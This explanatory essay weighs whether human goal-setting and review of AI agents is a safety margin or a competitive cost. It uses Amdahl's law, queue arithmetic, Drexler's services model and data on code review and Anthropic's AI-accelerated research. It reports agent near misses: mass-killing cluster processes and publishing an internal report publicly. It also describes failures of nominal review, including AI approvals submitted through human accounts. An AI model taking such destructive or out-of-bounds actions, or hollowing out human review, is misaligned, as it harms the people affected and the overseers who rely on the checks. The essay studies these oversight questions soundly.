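# Human Direction as a Speed Limit on AI: Safety Brake or Competitive Cost

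## The human speed limit and the two ways of reading it

Many AI systems depend on people to decide what the system should do and to check what it did. The human speed limit is the limit this dependence puts on AI work. However fast the system is, it can do no more in a day than people can ask for and check. Engineers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Some regard the limit as a safety margin, because when work has to wait for people, they stay informed and can refuse it. Others regard it as a cost and expect competition among firms and states to remove it.

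Software development shows the limit clearly. A programmer describes a fault in a few sentences and hands it to a coding agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs the tests and, some minutes later, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. The change then waits until the afternoon, because the colleague who must approve it has four others to review first.

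Measured delays only partly fit this picture. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. But 57.7 percent of all merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created, which left little time for anyone to read them. The comparison does not isolate time spent waiting for people, because harder changes probably attract more comments and some of the reviews and comments came from bots.

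### Goal-setting, review and the loop

Goal-setting means a person decides what an AI system should do and what counts as success. Human review means a person examines the system's proposed action or finished work and can stop or change it. In the example, the programmer set the goal and the colleague did the review.

People can automate one of these jobs and keep the other. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop", in which somebody or something produces the code and tests. Morris expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want what it produces. Programmers have not settled who should run the how loop. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of the human effort that AI-assisted work requires, argues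 that automatic checking would not make goal-setting unnecessary, because finding out whether an answer is correct does not reveal what the correct answer is. For example, a test that can reject a billing page for adding up wrongly cannot determine whether the company should bill by the month.

Much of the vocabulary for where people stand in such a process comes from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the eye of an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. Applied to AI in general, a person *in the loop* approves each action, and a person *on the loop* watches and can step in. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to step in before the action takes effect. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) notes that lawyers also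 write "off the loop" for this last arrangement. The colleague with the queue is in the loop. If the agent merged its own changes while an engineer watched and could halt it, that engineer would be on the loop. If it merged them overnight with nobody watching, everyone would be out of the loop. Morris uses "on the loop" differently, for engineers who improve the instructions and automatic checks around an agent instead of inspecting what it makes.

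Only the in-the-loop arrangement makes every action wait for a person. An agent with a person on the loop runs at its own speed, and that person has to notice a mistake while there is still time to stop it. People who are out of the loop may still have set the agent's goal.

### Amdahl's law

People usually estimate how much the human steps slow the whole process with Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process cannot raise total speed beyond the limit set by the parts that stay slow.

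Let the original job take one unit of time, and let *h* be the share of that time that stays human. Machines do the remaining 1 − *h*, and do it *a* times faster than before. The job now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*, so the overall speedup is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

As *a* grows without limit, the second term in the denominator shrinks to nothing and S approaches 1/*h*. Take a job that used to fill ten hours, one of which went on instructions and review, so that *h* = 0.1:

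| Machine speedup on the other nine hours (a) | Time for the whole job | Overall speedup (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour and about half a minute | 9.9 |
| without limit | 1 hour | 10 |

A machine a thousand times faster than the old method still yields less than a tenfold gain. Cutting the hour of human time to thirty minutes would raise the maximum gain to twentyfold.

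The formula leaves out waiting time. If the hour of human work includes a review that sits in a queue until the next morning, the real gain is smaller than the table suggests. The formula also assumes a fixed job, but a firm with fast agents will often give them more jobs. The limit is then the number of changes people can review in a day. A reviewer who has six hours a day and spends half an hour on each change can review twelve, and an agent that produces a change every six minutes will produce that many in 72 minutes.

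Liang applies the same algebra to the direction of AI, replacing *h* with the share of decisions that the agent cannot infer from what it already knows. Liang acknowledges that this does not prove a law of nature. The result follows from assuming that a constant share of decisions needs a person, and it fails if, for instance, an agent learns its user's wishes quickly enough during a task. Amdahl's law does not keep *h* at a tenth either. The two readings concern whether people will keep it there and whether they should.

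### Drexler's services and the objection from competition

The dispute took much of its present form from a report by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured a single superintelligent agent with its own goals, as Nick Bostrom did in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead proposed the AI services model, in which advanced AI consists of many task-performing services directed by people. The standard example is a translation system, which might know more history and chemistry than any human translator and still only take in text and return text. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could come to cover nearly every task, and improve quickly, without any one system working to improve itself. The model also includes agents, as products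 built for particular jobs. People supply the goals, so the services are "guided by concrete human goals".

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* accepts that competition will favor direct machine control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance or financial trading. Drexler expected people to keep making strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes, because a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer people excellent options. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler also gave the blunter reason that top decision makers "would not want to give up their power".

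Drexler raised the worry in his report that such an arrangement might not survive competition, and answered that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops. Some readers were not satisfied. In *Book Review*, a sympathetic account published on Slate Star Codex in 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a service that drafts plans for a paperclip maker and hands them to a person, who reviews them and makes paperclips ten percent more effectively. An agent acting on its own would do better, which suggested to Alexander that somebody would eventually feel pressure to build one. He added that Drexler disagreed, but that the reasons were not clear to him. Several readers had already pointed to an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on why AI tools tend to turn into agents.

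### A margin or a cost

On the first reading, the hours in the queue are useful because somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so tests before release will miss some failures. Those failures can include deleted files, leaked data and unauthorized payments. Small error rates also strengthen the case for checking, because they compound over a long task. Liang calculates that if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a task of a hundred steps succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person would have to check at least every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work above an 80 percent chance of success.

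Drexler also valued review for a reason that doesn't depend on error. In design work, finding out what people want is part of the job. If a client sends back the architect's drawings because the kitchen faces the wrong way, the extra time is part of designing the house and no reason for complaint.

The same queue can also be read as a competitive cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, grants that oversight matters but notes that it can be expensive for those who deploy agents and can undermine agents' main benefit, which is working without supervision. Morris complains that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes two ways out in his February 2026 essay *The Final Bottleneck*. A project can limit what comes in, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people it does not yet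 trust. Or it can give in and have machines review what machines write, at least before anything reaches a person.

Someone who holds the cost reading can accept that review has value. They need only think that review is worth less to whoever decides whether to keep it than it costs them, and that a rival who drops it gets ahead. Someone who sees review as a safety margin can also accept that it is expensive. The two camps can agree on how long work waits for review and still disagree about whether firms and governments will keep paying for it when they could stop.

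### Review in name only

Both forecasts assume that one can tell whether people are still checking. That may be hard to tell if people stay in the process and click the button but no longer examine anything. Such nominal review exists on paper but leaves too little time, information or authority to catch errors. The problem came up early in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with an operator on the loop, if supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

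Mitchell and colleagues describe one way this happens with AI agents. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and the user, who has approved the last thirty requests without incident, stops paying close attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than their overseers can keep up with, and warns that it can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything fails.

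The evidence from software is mixed and hard to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that review had recovered. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the usual rate for code that people write. But for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person to look was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Agent code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

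*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives a bleaker picture from a different sample. Among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI agents did all the reviewing in 57.63 percent of cases and people did all of it in 8.08 percent. The agents' share was nearly as high for human-written code, at 52.93 percent. These counts would miss any maintainer who read a change without leaving a comment. Records can also overstate human review. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that 71 of 263 merges that satisfied the review rule at the startup Bashi AI did so only because an AI agent had submitted an approval through a person's account.

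Nominal review is arguably worse than either outcome the two camps foresee. The organization is still slowed somewhat and gets little protection, while its records still show a human in the loop.

### What would decide between the readings

Whether the speed limit is better read as a safety brake or a competitive cost depends largely on what it protects in a given setting. Adding a person does not by itself fix a machine's weaknesses, and in *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call it a trap when policymakers habitually respond to worries about an algorithm by inserting a human into the decision. Removing reviewers does harm if they catch mistakes that nothing else would catch, but otherwise the limit is clearly better read as a cost. The size of that cost also depends on the setting, since an hour's delay matters little to a hospital planning next year's budget but a great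 deal to a trading desk.

A firm that would bear all the damage from an unreviewed failure has its own reasons to keep reviewers, but if most of the damage would fall on customers or strangers, the same firm may profit from skipping review. Crootof and colleagues point out that law also already regularly affects whether people stay in the loop.

Finally, machines might do the checking instead of people. Liang concedes that automated tests and formal proofs could remove almost all the human work of verification where a machine can establish correctness, as it often can for code and mathematics. Strategy, design and writing have no such test, so the choice is still between waiting for a person to check the work and going ahead without one.

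## What a human pace protects

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, and a clerk has to approve each one. The clerk may notice that a $4,000 refund should have been $40 and refuse it before any money moves. If the agent keeps misreading one supplier's prices, the clerk can halt it after two or three bad refunds instead of several hundred. After some months the clerk also knows a good deal about how the agent goes wrong, which helps the owner decide whether to let it handle warranty claims too. If a customer complains about a refund, the owner can ask the clerk who reviewed it.

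The clerk's slow pace is useful here in four ways. People can catch an error before it takes effect, stop a fault before it repeats, and stay informed enough to judge the next decision, and somebody remains who can answer for the result. One clerk may do all four, but they do not all require the agent to wait. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for what happens before or during an action and separates it from oversight. Refusing a refund and halting the agent are control in this sense, while learning from past refunds and answering for them can happen the next day.

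### What each protection needs

Catching an error before it takes effect requires a wait, but the wait matters mainly for actions that nobody can undo. If the shop can recover a mistaken refund tomorrow, checking it tomorrow is nearly as good as checking it today. The wait also helps only if the clerk can tell a bad refund from a good one, and reviewers often fail to do this. Stopping a repeated fault is less demanding, since a person on the loop can do it.

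Staying informed is harder to define. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks readers to imagine running a large company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. In one eight-hour day, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or twenty ordinary weeks. A chief executive who met them once a week would have nearly two years of work to catch up on at each meeting. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about whole societies, arguing that if AI greatly speeds up change, they will by default have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

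A slower pace gives people time to understand the work, but they may not use it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers become competent by doing the work themselves and lose that competence as they hand over more of the work. A better AI system can therefore weaken oversight, because people trust it with more. If this is right, a clerk who only approves refunds will eventually judge them less well than one who still issues a few by hand. The shop would still wait for the first clerk's approval, even though that approval had become a weaker check.

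Aguirre argues that people and organizations have to be accountable because nobody can hold an AI system responsible. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, worry that military leaders could escape punishment for war crimes by blaming their automated systems, which would remove one reason to obey the laws of war. But accountability doesn't require delay. A law can make the shop's owner pay for every bad refund whether or not anyone looked at it. Aguirre proposes this rule, called strict liability, for the developers of the most dangerous systems. A slower pace does make it fairer to blame an individual, since a clerk who has only half a second to decide isn't really making a decision.

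### Harm done before anyone notices

The benefit of slowness is clearest for a fault that repeats, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. The expected harm before somebody stops the agent is

harm = actions per hour × share harmful × harm per harmful action × hours until noticed

An agent that issues 1,000 refunds an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong will issue 8 bad refunds on average if nobody notices for 8 hours. If it has to wait for a clerk and manages only 20 refunds an hour, the average over the same 8 hours falls to 0.16, which means about a 15 percent chance of at least one bad refund.

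| Refunds per hour | Time until someone notices | Refunds issued by then | Expected bad refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 8,000 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 hours | 160 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 160 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 400 hours | 8,000 | 8 |

The lower two rows show the limits of slowing the agent down. Someone who notices the problem within ten minutes protects the shop as well as a fiftyfold slowdown does. If nobody intervenes and the shop has 8,000 refunds to issue, 8 will be bad at either speed, though the slow agent will take 400 hours to issue them all. Slowness gives people more time to look, which protects the shop only if someone looks and acts.

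Even when people do look, how much a slower pace helps depends on how they discover the fault. If a manager reads the log every morning, a slower agent does less damage between readings. If the shop investigates only after the third complaint, three customers are harmed at any speed, and a slower agent only reduces the number of further refunds that go out while the complaints come in. The formula also measures time from when the fault begins. If people can discover the fault only through its damage, and take 8 hours to notice the first bad refund, the totals become 9 and 1.16.

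In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on why agents need more than a human in the loop, Passi and Singh name three oversight practices: auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering. Audits protect more when they happen more often. With a daily audit, a fault that starts at a random moment runs for 12 hours on average and causes 12 bad refunds at the faster speed. An hourly audit would cut that to an average of half a refund.

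Auditing cannot help much when a single action does all the damage. An agent can delete the shop's customer records with one command, and it makes little difference whether that is the only command it runs that hour or one of a thousand. People also cannot always notice in time. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

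### Oversight beside the work

Drexler argues in the 2019 report that AI research mostly need not wait while people review it. He was answering a competitive worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The worry is that waiting for people would delay every round.

Drexler begins his answer by separating three kinds of human involvement. *Participation* means acting inside the research process, such as choosing the next experiment, and it can cause delay. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things such as information flows, resource use and the capabilities of finished components, so that people can intervene for safety. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the research loop, so the loop need not stop for them. A laboratory could therefore automate participation while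 keeping human guidance and monitoring.

This works only if the loop can run without hurting anyone, so Drexler separates basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools, from applications that act on the world. Basic research can go through many rounds without directly affecting outsiders, but many applications will need extensive human involvement during development. In biomedical research, for example, Drexler wants strong human oversight of experiments on living subjects, clinical uses and the allocation of funds. He acknowledges that his argument that oversight need not slow things down covers only basic research, and he leaves open what monitors should look for and when they should intervene.

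Elsewhere in the report, Drexler suggests how applications could demand less human attention. A system could predict whether people would care about an action and, separately, whether they would approve of it. If they would probably care but their approval was uncertain, the system would ask them, while most actions would go ahead without a question.

If Drexler is right, human direction creates little competitive disadvantage, but it also slows research very little. Suppose an automated laboratory produces a new version of a system every day and people need a week to assess one. They will always be about seven versions behind. The laboratory can hold new versions back until people have assessed them, which moves the human speed limit from research to release. Or it can release them unassessed, in which case guidance and monitoring offer little protection. On Drexler's argument, safety therefore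 depends mostly on checks before release, and people still need time to do them.

The gate also stops less harm than the argument requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes near misses from the company's own use of it. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Either action could have done harm without any application being released. An automated check blocked both, which supports Drexler's proposal to use AI to monitor AI. But the check protected the company without slowing its work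 to a human pace, so these cases show that the agent's work needs checking and are only weak evidence that a person must do it.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Someone who only monitors an AI system may be too late to stop an irreversible action. Hendrycks and colleagues give this as one reason to keep people in the loop on key decisions. They argue that the inner workings of AI systems are inscrutable and that their results are often reasonable but not highly reliable. A person can double-check an irreversible decision and avoid foreseeable errors. Hendrycks and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human will always decide whether to launch.

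Their historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not pass it on. The cause was a technical malfunction. The example supports human judgment more than it supports delay. An officer who followed protocol and treated the warning as a real attack would have added a few minutes of delay without changing the outcome.

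AI systems have become more reliable since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, which weakens the half of their argument about reliability. The half about irreversibility holds up better, since rare errors can still justify a check if the loss is large enough. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a billion dollars, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars, so a 50-dollar check is worth making if the reviewer would catch at least one such error in twenty. The same check on a 40-dollar refund would cost more than the refund.

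### Aguirre's tools and limits

Aguirre considers AI systems most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Besides checks on particular decisions, he wants governments to prevent that combination until people know how to control it. People would instead build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but does not fully have all three properties. Aguirre counts Drexler's AI services model as one way to do this because it builds broad abilities from parts that people can follow.

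Aguirre's standard for human control has two parts. People must be deeply involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system acts on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A person who merely clicks "yes, go ahead" on advice that has always been good would not meet the first part of the standard.

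The essay also proposes that governments impose a speed limit on AI. They would cap the computing rate behind a model's output, starting at 10^20 operations per second, and the total computation that goes into the model at 10^27 operations. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. Aguirre proposes them because he thinks no one could control a system that is both far faster and far more complex than its controller. The essay compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants.

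The caps would not bring machines down to a human pace, however. By Aguirre's rough conversion, a hundredth of the proposed rate corresponds to about a thousand H100s, a common AI chip in 2025. A system well under the cap could still produce far more than anybody could read. Because the cap only limits how far machines can outpace people, other parts of the plan have to ensure that people check what the machines do. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, as Aguirre acknowledges. The essay cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years, a system under a fixed cap could do what would once have taken almost a hundred times the permitted computation.

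### Aiming the review

Aguirre's limit is at least deliberate. Nobody designed the ordinary human speed limit, which arises wherever work passes through a person's hands, so it may slow the wrong work. A spelling correction on the shop's home page can wait two days for approval, while an agent with the right password can change the payment system at once. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk about how people might stay in charge of advanced AI, John Schulman (2023) fears that rules would make this worse, because regulators might come under pressure in one occupation after another to stop AI from doing work it could do well. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because, he says, their union lobbied for them.

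Reviewing the wrong actions reduces safety as well as wasting time, because it uses up reviewers' attention. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of agent actions appeared irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of the study. At that rate, a reviewer with six hours to check 1,000 actions would have about 22 seconds for each. Checking only the eight irreversible ones would allow 45 minutes for each. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers as concluding that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

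The natural reply to the objection is to choose which decisions people review according to their stakes and reversibility. Schulman proposed a "leash" that would make the AI system itself stop and ask before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits rather than just press "okay", and the system might have to teach the background first and even set a quiz. That would be intolerable for every refund but may be reasonable for a few decisions a week. Drexler similarly suggested in the 2018 talk that a system should offer people options before it takes an action with large effects. Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, says the design must let people stop when a decision calls for it without making them stop at every small step.

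Coding tools already do some of this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan before it starts, and the user can edit or reject it. Users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. Plans may be worse or more a matter of taste, and most single actions are probably routine. Still, the gap suggests that people exercise more judgment when a decision calls for it. Anthropic now uses an automated check to screen single actions for ones that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

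Other protections do not require a reviewer at every step, so the agent can work as fast as before. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that each copy of an agent can run in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only what the task needs. Engineers can also keep earlier versions of the code to undo a bad change, and can release a new version to one percent of users first. In the arithmetic above, sandboxing and undoing changes reduce the harm per harmful action. Releasing to one percent of users reduces it a hundredfold if harm is proportional to the number of users.

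Aimed review also has weaknesses. A person or program has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on context. For example, sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but the same code may leak secrets if the repository is public. In a test by Anthropic, the automated check let through 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands. A reader of Lee's essay objected that a capable enough system could break out of its sandbox, or persuade people to approve its plans by producing good ones for long enough. Lee does not expect AI systems to become that capable, so much of the disagreement is about how capable they will become.

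Aiming human review at the riskiest cases can also strengthen one protection while weakening another. A clerk who sees only the rare, large refunds has more time to catch an error in each, but learns less about ordinary refunds and may be slower to recognize what is odd about a large one. To keep the clerk competent at handling large refunds, a shop could have them issue a random sample of ordinary ones by hand, though this would add some delay to the lowest-risk refunds.

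For large decisions in the physical world, the delay from human review may hardly matter. Lee gives the example of a factory that an AI system designs in five minutes. Building it will still take months or years, so a week spent reviewing the plans adds little to the total time and may improve them. A software change can take effect as soon as somebody approves it, so a week of review would be most of the wait.

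## Why waiting for people costs more as machines get faster

An hour's wait for approval adds little to a job that takes a machine a whole day, but it makes a ten-minute job take seven times as long. The faster the machine, the more work it could have done during the same review. Amdahl's law gives the size of this increase.

Take again the ten-hour job with one hour of human instructions and review, so that *h* = 0.1. With people in place, the overall speedup is S = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*). If a machine took over the human hour as well and did it *a* times faster, the whole job would run *a* times faster. Dividing *a* by S gives the price of waiting, the factor by which removing people would raise output:

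a / S = 1 + h(a − 1)

| Machine speedup (a) | Overall speedup with people | Overall speedup without people | Price of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 10.9 |

When the machine is twice as fast as the old method, removing human reviewers raises output by 10 percent, and many managers would give up that gain for the protection reviewers provide. When the machine is a hundred times as fast, a firm without reviewers finishes almost eleven jobs for every one that a rival with reviewers finishes. As machines improve, a limit that sacrifices little output today can sacrifice far more, even if the rules and the reviewers' speed stay the same.

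Removing people saves 30 minutes per job at the lowest speed in the table and 59 minutes at the highest, and it can never save more than the hour that people took. The elevenfold gain therefore matters only to someone with more jobs waiting. A town that needs one new bus timetable a year saves an hour, while a software company with a long list of unbuilt features could build eleven times as many in the same time.

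The formula also assumes that the machine sets goals and checks results as well as people did. At a machine speedup of 2, the gain from removing people disappears if doing so spoils more than one job in eleven. At a speedup of 100, the firm would still produce more usable work than it did with people even if nine jobs in ten were spoiled, provided that a spoiled job wastes only the time spent on it. A discarded draft roughly meets that condition, but a change that deletes customers' records does not.

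### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its AI model, Claude, to build later versions of Claude. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

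Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even an inflated count of lines is relevant to review. If engineers work the same hours as before but produce eight times as many lines, they have an eighth as much time for each one. In that time they have to describe the task, read the result and correct it. Unless directing and reviewing took less than an eighth of an engineer's day in 2024, each line now gets less human attention than it did then.

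Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used the same figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. Assuming that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, he concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if work other than coding used to fill half of people's time, and every piece of code still needed as much of it, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers have cut the human work behind each line, or that many of the extra lines matter little.

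Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. It now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A backlog of decisions has formed too, because employees working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Faster code review would not reduce that backlog, since somebody still has to choose among the projects.

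### Queues in other software teams

Reviewers elsewhere face a similar increase in volume. Anthropic notes that programmers made about one billion commits, or saved changes to code, on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. The supply of reviewers is unlikely to have kept up, although many commits never go to a reviewer and the queues may not have grown fourteenfold. In an October news report for TechRadar, *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) called review the next bottleneck.

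Amdahl's law understates what happens to a busy reviewer because it leaves out time spent in the queue. Suppose one person reviews for six hours a day and needs half an hour per change on average, so that twelve changes a day is the most they can handle. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard formula for a single queue gives these average waits before a review begins:

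| Changes arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait, in reviewing hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 percent | 0.5 |
| 9 | 75 percent | 1.5 |
| 11 | 92 percent | 5.5 |
| 12 or more | 100 percent | grows without limit |

Going from nine changes a day to eleven is an increase of less than a quarter, but it nearly quadruples the wait. A team can double its use of coding agents with little trouble and then find that a small further increase delays everything until the next day.

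Public projects offer some measurements, though they may not resemble a private firm with paying customers. The median merge time reported earlier for agent changes that drew a review or comment was 2.2 hours. If an agent needed ten minutes to write such a change, about 93 percent of the total time came after it finished writing. Many projects probably have little or no queue, however, because most merged agent changes go through too quickly for anyone to read them.

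The work in the queue is also getting larger. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, studied the public code repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. In a small but growing share of cases, one person's output for a day would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, which is too much code for anyone to read carefully in half an hour.

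A team could shorten the queue by letting automated tests decide, but it would then merge changes that reviewers would have rejected. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults. Agents have improved since, so the share is probably lower now.

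### Who chooses the next step

Removing people from goal-setting is different from removing them from review, and Anthropic has tested part of the first. It looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those points and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's.

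The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human had gone astray. In a footnote, it reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

How often a model would improve on a researcher depends on how often the researcher goes wrong. If the researcher goes wrong in a share *p* of cases, and the two results hold for research in general, the model's step is better in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of cases. For a researcher who goes wrong one time in ten, that is 24 percent. It reaches half only if the researcher goes wrong about 68 percent of the time. A laboratory that let the model choose every step would therefore usually gain nothing and would sometimes lose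 a good decision. The model is more useful as a second opinion, but then a person has to recognize when its suggestion is better, and the work has to wait for that person.

The test could overstate or understate Claude's current judgment. The judge was another copy of Claude, which may favor Claude's way of working, but the models have improved since April. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about goals.

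Claude does far better when people have fixed the goal and the measure of success. In one Anthropic experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents designed all their own experiments. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people could not have learned this from the high score alone.

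This evidence favors removing people from some kinds of review before removing them from goal-setting. Where people can define a measure of success in advance, a machine can apply it thousands of times, but a person still has to notice when the measure stops tracking what people want. A firm could also gain much of the available speed while people still set the goals. Suppose the human hour in the ten-hour job consists of six minutes of goal-setting and 54 minutes of review. At a machine speedup of 100, automating the review alone would cut the job from 65 minutes to 12. Automating the goal-setting too would cut it to six.

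Anthropic describes three futures that differ largely in who sets the direction. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing don't produce good research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI systems do most of the work of AI development while people keep setting research directions and judging results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards this future. In the third, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, the supply of computing sets the pace, and people mostly shift to overseeing the systems and verifying their work.

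Waiting for people sacrifices the most progress in the second future, because very fast machines still depend on a few human decisions. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 9 percent limits the total speedup to about 11 times, and 1 percent limits it to 100 times. The company argues that even models that never learn to choose problems well would bring compounding acceleration, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In the third future, people no longer hold development back, so any remaining review must keep up with the machines or come after the fact.

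### METR's measurement of the speedup

Code output shows how busy a laboratory is, but not how fast its models improve. METR studied the pace of improvement at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

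METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation for the lower estimate is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was.

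*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train the models, does not explain the change.

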